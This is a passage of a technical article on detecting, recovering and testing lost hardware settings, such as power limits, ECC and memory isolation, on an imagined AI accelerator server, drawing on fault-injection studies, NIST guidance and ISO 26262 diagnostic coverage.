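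The best choice is therefore the least disruptive action that refreshes the faulty state. After their proton test, Memon and colleagues recommend escalating in steps. A supervisor program would restart a crashed process, and a failed known-answer check would trigger a reload of the model or the accelerator's logic. More disruptive actions would follow only if the refreshed system failed again. They based this recommendation on what each action refreshes, and did not compare recovery strategies under the proton beam.

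### How the board in the proton test recovered

During the proton test, the operators usually began with the least disruptive action available and escalated if it failed. The seven interruptions ended as follows:

| Recovery | Interruptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Process restart | 2 | One process ended without a recorded message, and one crashed with a memory access error |
| Reboot or board reset | 4 | A photograph shows a kernel crash in one case. In the others, progress or the connection stopped |
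| Sequence including a power cycle | 1 | The board repeatedly failed to start under the beam |

For one of the four in the middle row, the recovery record is incomplete, so that interruption may have needed more than a reboot.

A successful recovery does not identify the cause of a fault, so the record does not establish that two faults were in a process, four in the operating system and one in the hardware. After every recovery, the test procedure also reloaded the programmable logic and the model. A "process restart" therefore refreshed much more than the process, and either reload may have cleared the fault. For the process that ended without a message, Memon and colleagues could not rule out an ordinary software error.

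The power cycle is even harder to interpret. The board had failed to start several times with the beam on, and it worked after the operators turned off the beam and cycled the power. At the rates observed with the wider beam, interruptions would have come every 2 to 11 minutes on average, and Linux took about a minute to start. New faults could plausibly have interrupted repeated starts, so turning off the beam may have been enough without the power cycle. Settings can likewise be lost again after each reboot if an operator keeps rebooting a server while the cause of the fault is still active.

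Corrected errors also continued at one memory address after a reboot that should have rewritten that part of memory. The board reported them in nine blocks, some before the reboot and some after. Either the memory cell had a lasting fault or new flips kept occurring there. ECC corrected each read, so software never received the wrong value.

The wrong outputs are another reason for caution. Both times they occurred, the next block failed to launch after the scheduled reload. If the same fault caused the wrong outputs and the failed launches, it was somewhere the reload did not reach. The fact that an error has stopped is therefore weak evidence of recovery unless a test has passed since the reload.

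Stirk and colleagues had earlier tested a similar board with neutrons and power-cycled it after each of 68 failures. Power cycling is a simple way to return to a known state, but it doesn't show whether a smaller step would have worked.

### NIST's recovery guidelines

NIST's resiliency guidelines cover the recovery of firmware and "critical data", which includes configuration settings and security policies. The 2017 draft, which NIST finalised in 2018, bases recovery on a root of trust. This is a component the rest of the system has to rely on, because nothing else can detect when it misbehaves.

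The draft requires the recovery to be carried out by the root of trust for recovery, or by components in a chain of trust that starts from it. Software running under the host's operating system must not be able to interfere. A recovery script on the imagined server's host would not meet this requirement. A management controller could, if the maker had secured it well enough, because NIST allows one device to depend on another for recovery.

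Recovery can be automatic, manual or a mix of both. Automatic recovery is faster when an attack affects many machines, while manual recovery gives an administrator time to collect evidence. For the power limit, a reasonable mix is to reload the value automatically but require a person to release the device from quarantine.

NIST also warns that restoring the version an attacker exploited can lead to repeated attacks and recoveries. The equivalent mistake for settings is reloading the correct power limit without fixing the flaw that let someone change it.

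Restoring firmware can itself cause a setting to be lost, because the restored firmware may be unable to read settings that another version stored. NIST wants the firmware to remain compatible with those settings or convert them, but accepts a reset to defaults as the minimum. Every firmware recovery should therefore end with a full check of the settings against the inventory.

The guidelines fit some settings better than others. NIST says critical data typically survives a power cycle, which is true of ECC mode but not of NVIDIA's software power limit. The draft also requires devices to protect their factory defaults at least as well as their firmware. That helps a device start reliably, but a default of 700 W is still wrong for the imagined server, however well it is protected.

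### Fallback images

A fallback image is a spare copy of a device's firmware or circuit design, used when the main copy fails. Microchip's *Mutable Code/Data Recovery* describes keeping the spare image and its configuration data away from the main copy. The spare can be a limited version that does little more than install an update. Only authorised people should be able to start the recovery.

Many FPGAs use this method. They have an application image for normal work and a factory image to load if the application image fails. The Arria 10, an Altera FPGA that Intel used to sell under its own name, shows how many conditions this can depend on:

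- The fallback does not work if the last 576 bytes of the application image are corrupted, according to Intel's *Why is the Remote System Upgrade (RSU) not falling back*.
- After a watchdog timeout, the factory image loads only if it starts at address 0x00000020, as Intel explains in another notice.
- The checksum ignores bytes that read 0xFFFF, so an image with that kind of damage may load anyway, Intel warns.
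- If the FPGA starts directly with the application image, the designer has to turn on an option called "Auto-restart configuration after error", according to Intel.

The last condition is a setting that belongs in the inventory, because losing it removes the fallback while the device continues to work normally.

In an unresolved case on Altera's forum, Fabian's factory image turned on the watchdog and then loaded a valid application image. The application image never sent the watchdog a heartbeat, so he expected a timeout and a return to the factory image, but neither happened.

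Farabi, an Altera support contact, and FabianL, the same user, discussed possible reasons. The timeout might have been too long, or the switch between images might have cleared the watchdog's enable setting, since some reconfigurations reset settings. FabianL replied that he had confirmed the setting before the switch, and he cited another test as proof that the watchdog worked. He withdrew that test's result in a later thread, *Arria 10*. Nobody has established whether the watchdog was running after the application image loaded, so the case does not prove that the setting was lost.

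A successful fallback to the factory image may not restore a site's settings, because the image contains the values its designer chose. The operator has to check those values before the device resumes work.

### Recomputing inside the accelerator

An accelerator can also recover from some errors by itself. The Safe-NEureka design has a grid of 16 arithmetic units that software can split into two halves. In performance mode, the halves do different work. In redundancy mode, they check each other:

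1. Both halves calculate the same small part of the output, called a tile. One half runs a clock cycle behind the other, so a disturbance is less likely to cause the same error in both.
2. A checker compares the two results before either reaches memory.
3. If they match, the accelerator stores the result and moves its checkpoint to the next tile.
4. If they differ, it logs the error, returns to the checkpoint, reloads the inputs and recalculates the tile.

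This is called a rollback. In the simplest case it takes 90 clock cycles, or 0.18 microseconds at the design's 500 MHz. Software recovery takes longer because it clears the accelerator and restarts the whole job. Tedeschi and colleagues estimate that performance would fall by half at about 2,000 faults per second with software recovery, compared with a million per second with the rollback.

The paper also reports simulations of 100,000 faults for each of two types of calculation. Without protection, 6.5–7.6% of the faults led to a wrong result. Redundancy mode reduced this to 0.20–0.25% but cut throughput by about half. These results come from simulations of the circuit, not measurements on a finished chip.

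The rollback protects computation but not configuration. The configuration registers are in the controller, which uses three copies and a majority vote. As with any triplicated register, this corrects a flipped bit but not a wrong value written by software. Both halves would use that value, so their results would match, and repeating the calculation would give the same wrong result.

Redundancy mode is a safety-relevant setting in those registers. If software switched the accelerator to performance mode, the comparisons would stop, but the results would remain correct until a fault occurred. The main visible sign would be faster execution. In one benchmark, a layer took 38.9 microseconds in redundancy mode and 21.4 in performance mode, so a windowed watchdog that timed each layer could detect the change.

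Tedeschi and colleagues also injected bit flips into a controller without the triple copies. Most faults with a visible effect produced wrong results instead of hangs, often because a corrupted counter made the accelerator skip part of its work. This is further evidence that control values can be corrupted silently, although these bits control a calculation and do not set power or memory limits.

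### Work done since the last good check

A failed check shows that a setting is wrong now, but not when it changed. Unless a log or change counter gives the time, all work since the last good check is suspect. What to do with that work depends on the setting:

| Lost setting | Treatment of the work |
|---|---|
| Power limit | Usually keep it, if the known-answer test passes and the logs show no other errors |
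| ECC mode | Repeat important work, or confirm the results another way |
| Memory isolation | Repeat work that another program could have altered. Treat exposed data, passwords and keys as stolen |
| FPGA configuration or another setting that directs computation | Discard and repeat |

Repeating a job cannot undo a disclosure, so the operator also has to tell the affected users.

A long training job saves checkpoints, copies of its progress from which it can restart. After a loss of settings that could have affected the results, the job should restart from the latest checkpoint saved before the last good check, because a newer one may contain errors that occurred while protection was missing.

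Suppose an operator checks a setting every T minutes, a job saves a checkpoint every C minutes, and containment takes d minutes after a failed check. The last good check was T minutes before the failed one, and the latest checkpoint before that was on average another C/2 minutes earlier. So

average work to repeat = T + C/2 + d

With hourly checks and a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the job repeats about 75 minutes of work. Checking every 10 seconds reduces this to just over 15 minutes. Even more frequent checks would barely help, because nearly all of the remaining repeated work comes from the time between checkpoints.

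The operator also has to keep old checkpoints long enough. In the worst case, the job has to return to one that is T + C + d old, which is just over 90 minutes with hourly checks. A job that keeps only its latest checkpoint might have no safe checkpoint to return to.

For work that produces separate results, such as labelling a batch of images, the server can hold each result until the next check passes. Safe-NEureka similarly compares a tile before storing it. If checks run every 10 seconds, the delay is acceptable for most batch jobs but not for a live conversation.

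### The imagined server loses its power limits

Suppose an old management service still has 700 W as its target. It restarts while all eight accelerators are running heavy jobs and applies that value to each of them.

| Time after the last good check | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | All eight limits are 500 W |
| 4 seconds | The service raises the limits to 700 W |
| 10 seconds | The checker finds the mismatch, stops new jobs from starting and saves the evidence |
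| 11.1 seconds | The recovery program has verified the reference copy and written 500 W to each accelerator |
| 15 seconds | The management controller reports 500 W for each, and the power meters agree |
| 20 minutes | An engineer finds the service's restart in the logs and corrects its target |
| 25 minutes | The known-answer test passes, and the server accepts new jobs again |

The overload lasts 7.1 seconds, well within the 40 seconds the power supply can tolerate. The jobs already running continue throughout, and the operator keeps their results.

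If the known-answer test is a large matrix multiplication, the power meters can check the limit under load at the same time.

If the limits had still read 700 W at 15 seconds, the recovery program would have had until the 44-second mark to reduce the load another way. It could have lowered the clock speeds, then paused the jobs if that failed.

### When the reload does not solve the problem

#### A service that rewrites the wrong value

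Suppose the management service applies its 700 W target every 30 seconds, not only when it starts. The limits rise again at 34 seconds, the checker finds the change at 40, and the recovery program corrects it at 41.1. The server then spends 7.1 of every 30 seconds, or about 24% of the time, without its intended limits. The recovery log would record each correction as a success, even though the power supply might never fully recover between overloads.

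A recovery program should treat repeated losses within a short period as one continuing fault. After the second loss, it can stop the service that is overwriting the limit or remove that service's permission to change it. If it can't identify what is overwriting the limit, it should pause the jobs and call an engineer.

#### A corrupt reference copy

If the reference copy's signature is invalid, the recovery program must not load any values from it. It can fetch the master copy from the other server and try again. If that also fails, it needs a conservative emergency value that an engineer chose in advance, such as 300 W. The manufacturer's default would be a poor choice because it overloads the power supply.

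A value with a valid signature can still be wrong, since a reviewer may have approved a mistake. If hundreds of accelerators fail the same check minutes after a new reference copy arrives, the copy is a more likely cause than hundreds of simultaneous hardware faults. The program should pause automatic reloads in that case, because continuing would spread the mistake to every device.

#### Endless reloads and resets

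Automatic recovery needs a limit on the number of attempts. For the imagined server, the program might allow two reloads and one GPU reset within an hour, then quarantine the accelerator. It has to store the count somewhere that survives each reset, such as on the management controller. If the count is in the host's memory, a reboot returns it to zero and the program can keep retrying forever.

Hardware recovery can loop too. If permanent damage in one half of Safe-NEureka made its results differ from the other half's every time, the accelerator would keep recalculating the same tile. A watchdog outside the accelerator could end the loop, and the operator would then have to take the device out of service.

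When quarantining an accelerator, the operator should disconnect the server from the network but leave the power and persistence mode on until someone has copied the logs and counters. Switching the server off immediately could erase the only record of what changed the setting.

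## Testing whether detection and recovery work

The alarms, the reference copy and the recovery program can also have faults, and an operator may not discover them until a real setting is lost. To find these faults earlier, engineers can deliberately change settings on an isolated machine and check whether the changes are detected and reversed.

### Preparing the test machine

The test machine should have the same hardware, firmware, driver and monitoring software as the production servers, but it should run no real jobs and have no connection to their network. It also needs its own reference copy of the settings, signed with a test key that production servers reject. Otherwise, a copy made deliberately wrong for a test could reach a production server and pass its signature check.

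On the imagined server, the engineer can load one accelerator at a time, so that removing a power limit won't overload the supply.

The monitoring should first run for a day with no changes, to count false alarms. Forey and Kerscher point out in *Functional Safety Verification for ISO 26262-Compliant Automotive Designs* that a safety mechanism has to trigger when there is a fault and not otherwise.

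Each test needs a time limit. As Gravagnone explains in *Functional Safety Analysis and Embedded Safety Mechanisms Implementation* (2025), ISO 26262 requires detection and reaction to finish before the hazard develops, which also limits the check interval. On the imagined server, detection and reaction should take at most 11.1 of the 40 seconds available. If they take 25 seconds in a test, the server is still safe, but something isn't working as designed. A separate machine should record the times, because some tests reboot the server.

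### Changing each setting

The engineer repeats each change through every authorised route in the map of writers.

| Change | Expected alarm | Time limit | Safe state | Final values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one power limit to 700 W by administrator command, management tool and, if possible, management controller | Wrong power limit | 11.1 seconds | No new jobs, limit back at 500 W | 500 W on all eight |
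| Reset an idle accelerator | Wrong power limit | Before its next job | Accelerator closed to jobs | 500 W, persistence mode on |
| Turn off persistence mode | Persistence mode off | 11.1 seconds | Current jobs continue, so the driver keeps the limits | On, with 500 W |
| Request ECC off without rebooting | Pending ECC off | 11.1 seconds | No reboots | Current and pending ECC on |
| Reboot with ECC off | Current ECC off | Before the first job | No jobs | Current and pending ECC on |
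| Turn off MIG mode, or delete a partition as an administrator and as a delegated user | MIG off or partition missing | Before the next job | Accelerator closed to jobs | MIG on, two partitions |
| Lower a temperature threshold by 5 °C | Wrong threshold | 11.1 seconds | No new jobs | Maker's value |
| Turn off the IOMMU in the BIOS, then through the management controller | IOMMU off | Before the first job | No jobs | On |

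The debug lock has no row because the engineer still cannot read it, so the record should list it as untested. After each test, the engineer checks every setting in the inventory, using a second path where possible.

### Disrupting the checks and the recovery

| Disruption | Expected alarm | Time limit | Safe state | Final values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the checking program | Missing heartbeat | 3 seconds | No new jobs | All settings match after a restart |
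| Freeze only the part that reads settings | Missing heartbeat | 3 seconds | No new jobs | All settings match after a restart |
| Block readings from the monitoring system | Missing readings | 30 seconds | No new jobs | All settings match, gap logged as unknown |
| Change one character in the test reference copy | Invalid signature | When the checker next loads it | No values loaded from that copy | Values from the master copy |
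| Substitute an old copy with a valid signature | Old version number | When the checker next loads it | No values loaded from that copy | Values from the current copy |
| Stop the recovery program after it has rewritten four of eight limits | Incomplete recovery | 40 seconds | No new jobs, lower clock speeds if needed | 500 W on all eight |

Freezing only the reading code shows whether the heartbeat really depends on the check.

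The engineer should interrupt the reload at several points, including between writing a value and reading it back. A program that logs success before the read-back might fail only when interrupted there. Cutting the power during a reload is a separate test, because the start-up script then has to finish the recovery.

#### Stopping the host tests only the heartbeat

A common way to test a watchdog is to crash the host deliberately. PHYTEC's *Hardware Watchdog* gives a Linux command for this, `echo c > /proc/sysrq-trigger`, for boards with a Texas Instruments AM62x processor. The test should confirm that the system crashes, the watchdog detects the crash, and the board resets. The engineer should also check what caused the reset, because Linux can be configured to reboot itself after a crash.

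This tests only the response to a missing heartbeat. To test a windowed watchdog like PHYTEC's, the engineer also has to send a heartbeat too early.

### Flipping bits in simulation

An operator can test the checking software against a simulated device, since there is no practical way to flip a chosen register bit inside a finished GPU. The test program flips each bit that the mask covers and checks that every flip raises an alarm. It also flips the counter bits outside the mask and checks that these flips raise none.

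When there are few enough bits, as in the eight-bit checksum example, a test can cover every wrong value and find the ones that the checksum misses. Testing the chip's own register protection requires the chip's design files, so the chip's maker normally has to do it.

The tests can be too weak to catch faults. Forey and Kerscher warn that code coverage, which measures how much of a design the tests exercise, does not show whether they would detect a fault there. They recommend mutation testing, in which a tool inserts artificial bugs to see whether any test fails. For the checking program, one such bug could be a mask that omits the 200 W bit. If every test still passes with that bug in place, the test set has a gap.

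### Diagnostic coverage

Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines diagnostic coverage as the proportion of a hardware element's failure rate that its safety mechanisms detect or control. *Active Learning For Repairable Hardware Systems With Partial Coverage* (2025) gives the corresponding ratio:

diagnostic coverage = detected failure rate / (detected failure rate + undetected failure rate)

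For safety, the relevant failures are the dangerous ones, and an alarm that comes after the harm doesn't count as detection. The calculation weights each type of failure by how often it happens. Suppose a fleet of servers loses power limits for five reasons, with these assumed rates:

| Cause | Losses per year | Alarm in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Management service applies an old target | 6 | Yes |
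| Benchmark script leaves the wrong limit | 8 | Yes |
| Accelerator reset | 5 | Yes |
| Technician replaces a board | 1 | Yes |
| Reboot, with jobs starting before the checker | 80 | No |

Suppose a checker detects losses from four of five causes but misses those from reboots. Testing each cause once would give a pass rate of 80%. But if reboots cause 80 of the 100 losses each year, the checker detects only the other 20, so its coverage is 20%. If reboots caused only one loss a year and the other causes still produced 20, coverage would be 95%, with the same test results.

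An overall detection rate can also hide a unit where tests detect no faults. *New categories of Safe Faults in a processor-based Embedded System* (2020) reports that test programs for the OR1200 processor detected 83.95% of 115,137 faults. They detected none of the 196 faults in a small unit named `cfgr`, and only 16.6% of those in the unit named `exception`. Excluding faults classed as safe raised the overall rate to 88.14% but left `cfgr` at zero.

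#### The ISO 26262 bands

ISO 26262 groups diagnostic coverage into three bands. A white paper by the chipmaker NXP gives their values as 60%, 90% and 99%. Microchip's *Safety Mechanisms Grouped by Technique References* lists the band for each technique in the 2018 edition, including several that an accelerator might use:

| Band | Coverage | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | Reading registers periodically, watchdog with its own clock but no window |
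| Medium | 90% | Reading back a sent message, watchdog with its own clock and a window |
| High | 99% | Monitoring both the timing and the order of a program's steps |

NXP uses the coverage bands to calculate how many failures remain undetected. If a part has 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, low coverage leaves 40 undetected, medium leaves 10 and high leaves 1.

These ratings are not test results. ISO (2011) labels the annex on diagnostic coverage "informative", meaning it is guidance, not a requirement, and a poor implementation can detect a smaller share of failures than its rating indicates. The ratio applies to random hardware failures, but a management service that keeps applying the wrong limit is a systematic failure, which Microchip describes as not mathematically predictable. The operator can still calculate the share of such losses detected, but shouldn't present the result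 as an ISO 26262 rating.

The standard also sets targets for hidden, or latent, faults in the safety mechanisms, such as an alarm that has stopped working. For ASIL D, the strictest safety level, Forey and Kerscher list a target of at least 90% for latent faults and 99% for faults that lead directly to a hazard. The tests that disable the checker or block its readings look for latent faults.

### How many trials are enough

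If a checker detects each loss with probability p, it detects all of n independent losses with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9 and n = 29,

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A checker that detects only 90% of losses therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 trials in a row, and a worse one has even less. So 29 passes with no misses support a claim of at least 90% detection at 95% confidence. For 99%, the engineer needs 299 trials, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The general formula, rounded up, is

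n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials with no misses | Trials with at most one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% detection | 29 | 46 |
| At least 99% detection | 299 | 473 |

Before starting, the engineer has to choose how many trials to run and how many misses to allow. Adding trials after a miss until the result looks acceptable would make the stated confidence too high. If the team fixes the checker after a miss, the count restarts, because the earlier trials tested different software.

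The trials also have to be independent and representative, so it is better to vary the accelerator, the wrong value, the workload and when the change happens. Sending the same command to the same accelerator 299 times, always just before a check, provides little more evidence than sending it once.

Testing five routes to the 99% level takes 299 trials each, or 1,495 in total, which is about 12 hours at 30 seconds per trial. ECC tests need reboots, so 299 of them at five minutes each would take about 25 hours. An operator might run only 29 ECC trials and record the weaker claim.

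These numbers apply only to the routes that the trials covered. Suppose all 299 trials changed the power limit through the driver, but 20% of real losses come through the management controller. If the checker misses all of those, its overall detection rate cannot exceed 80%, and more trials through the driver would not reveal the problem.

### Fault injection in the Belle II trigger

A study of a particle physics experiment shows that the result also depends on where an engineer looks for a fault. The experiment, Belle II at the SuperKEKB collider, produces too much data to store, so a trigger system selects what to keep in real time. Part of the trigger is a neural network on an FPGA close to the collisions, where radiation can flip bits.

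In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues simulated this circuit at the level of its registers and the logic between them. Data passes through preprocessing, the neural network, postprocessing and an output link. They injected 1,442,840 single-bit flips across 211,245 signals and looked for stalls, timeouts and output with an invalid format.

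The existing setup had two detectors, a watchdog inside the neural-network stage and a format check on the final output, and both worked only in simulation. A stall in any other stage showed up only later, as invalid output or a simulation that failed to finish on time.

The team then analysed the same simulation logs for signs of stalls at four points between stages. Data normally passes each point about every 125 nanoseconds, so they counted more than 2 microseconds of silence as a stall. The results for faults across the full design were:

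| Result | Existing detectors | With four added points |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network watchdog | 46.07% of runs | 0.37% |
| Stall at an added point | Not checked | 63.50% |
| Invalid output format | 42.57% | 36.11% |
| Timeout | 11.34% | 0% |
| No failure | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Mean time to failure | 110.4 microseconds | 44.1 microseconds |

The added detection points found the same failed runs, but sooner and closer to where the failures began. The earlier estimate of the time to failure was too long because it included the delay before detection. For faults in preprocessing, the estimate fell by as much as 78.7%.

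The output link showed no improvement because all four points come before it. An alarm's location could also differ from the fault's. When postprocessing stalled, it blocked the neural network's output, so in one campaign the analysis attributed 33% of runs with postprocessing faults to a stall at that output.

The study also shows that results depend on how faults are distributed across stages. One campaign injected faults into each stage in proportion to its number of signals, while the other injected them into every stage at the same rate. Postprocessing, which has under 3% of the signals, survived 53% of runs in the proportional campaign but only 0.03% in the equal-rate campaign. This stage is sensitive to faults, but radiation is less likely to hit it because it has so few signals.

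Sotiropoulos and colleagues injected faults far more often than radiation would cause them, because testing every signal separately would have taken about 488 days. They also assumed that every signal was equally likely to be hit. Their results are therefore useful for comparing the stages, but not for predicting failure rates in the experiment. The stated margins of error, all below two percentage points, account only for random sampling, not for these choices. The study did not examine lost protections or answers that were wrong but correctly formatted.

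On the imagined server, a power meter is the equivalent of an observation point after the last stage. Recording the time of each change, as well as the time of the alarm, keeps detection delay from distorting the results.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a design in every possible state, instead of trying examples. Busch, in *An Automated Formal Verification Flow for Safety Registers*, describes how Infineon applies it to the registers of automotive microcontrollers. The proofs can establish that:

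- a forbidden write does not change the register
- the value stays the same between permitted writes
- each reset clears only the registers that the specification assigns to it
- a detectable bit error raises an alarm, and no alarm occurs without an error.

The proof about resets would show how long a setting lasts, a question that recurs in the imagined server's inventory. The proof about bit errors covers more than 3,000 register bits and any combination of detectable errors among them. Testing those combinations one at a time would be impossible, whereas the longest proof took two hours.

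The few bugs Busch found were in the connections between local alarms and the chip's overall alarm signal. A register could therefore detect its own error without the rest of the chip receiving the alarm. Testing the register alone would have missed these bugs.

Infineon claims 100% diagnostic coverage of the register bits, but only for detectable faults. If a register has two copies and the same bit flips in both, comparing them won't reveal the error. The proof also assumes that the specification is right. If the specification gives the wrong default power limit, the proof will confirm that the chip resets to that wrong value. The proof doesn't rule out a permitted write of the wrong value either. Busch still expects a small number of fault simulations on the more detailed gate-level design.

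### What the other methods leave out

Simulation lets engineers flip any bit and follow the effect, but it is slow and usually leaves out most of the server's software. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes testing every possible fault as impractical for complex automotive chips.

Emulation runs the design on an FPGA, which is much faster than simulating it in software. Masar, Mrazek and Sekanina (2025), in *FPGA-Based Emulation and Fault Injection for CNN Inference Accelerators*, ran 217 complete inferences per second on an emulated NVIDIA accelerator design. They compare this with a software tool that ran 5.8 simulations per second of only two layers. The circuits they added to inject faults could change only the outputs of multipliers, so the experiment didn't test lost settings. An emulator also doesn't reproduce the finished chip's physical layout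 or electrical behaviour.

Physical injection uses the real chip, but the engineer often can't tell which bit changed, as in the proton test and the electromagnetic test of Intel's USB accelerator. Changing settings on the isolated machine tests the real software and routes, but not accidental bit flips inside the chip. An assessor therefore needs evidence from both the maker and the operator.

### The acceptance record

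Microchip's *Diagnostic Mechanisms* records each check's type, frequency, response, limitations and achievable coverage. An acceptance record can use the same fields and add the test results. The example below covers one setting on the imagined server, with invented results:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Setting and intended value | Power limit, 500 W on each of eight accelerators |
| Versions tested | Driver, accelerator firmware, management controller, BIOS, checker and reference copy |
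| Check and frequency | Readback every 10 seconds and after each initialisation |
| Response | Hold new jobs, save evidence, reload 500 W |
| Routes tested | Administrator command: 299 trials, no misses. Management tool: 299 trials, no misses |
| Routes not tested | Management controller, awaiting information from the maker |
| Longest time to alarm and to safe state | 10.0 seconds and 11.1 seconds |
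| False alarms in 24 hours | None |
| Tests of checker and recovery | All passed, including the interrupted reload |
| Final values | 500 W on all eight, confirmed by power meters |
| Evidence from the maker | None on accidental bit flips in the power-limit register |
| Decision | Accept only while the management controller cannot change power limits |
| Assessor and date | Name, signature and date |
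| Retest | After any change in the table below |

An update can change a default, how long a setting lasts or what a reading means. It can also affect the watchdog. On PHYTEC's boards, the Linux kernel sets the default timeout, while the bootloader and a hardware description file determine whether a timeout resets the board. The operator should therefore retest one updated machine before installing the update on the rest.

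| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Driver or accelerator firmware | All settings on the accelerators, their lifetimes, and recovery |
| Management controller or BIOS | Every route through that component, the IOMMU, and independent readings |
| Operating system kernel or bootloader | Watchdog timeout and reset, start-up scripts, and all settings after a reboot |
| Checker, recovery program or reference format | All disruption tests, plus one change to each setting |
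| Replacement accelerator or server board | All values on the new part, and one change to each of its settings |
| New management tool or account with write access | Every setting that it can change |
| Different power supply, cooling or workload | Time limits and intended values |
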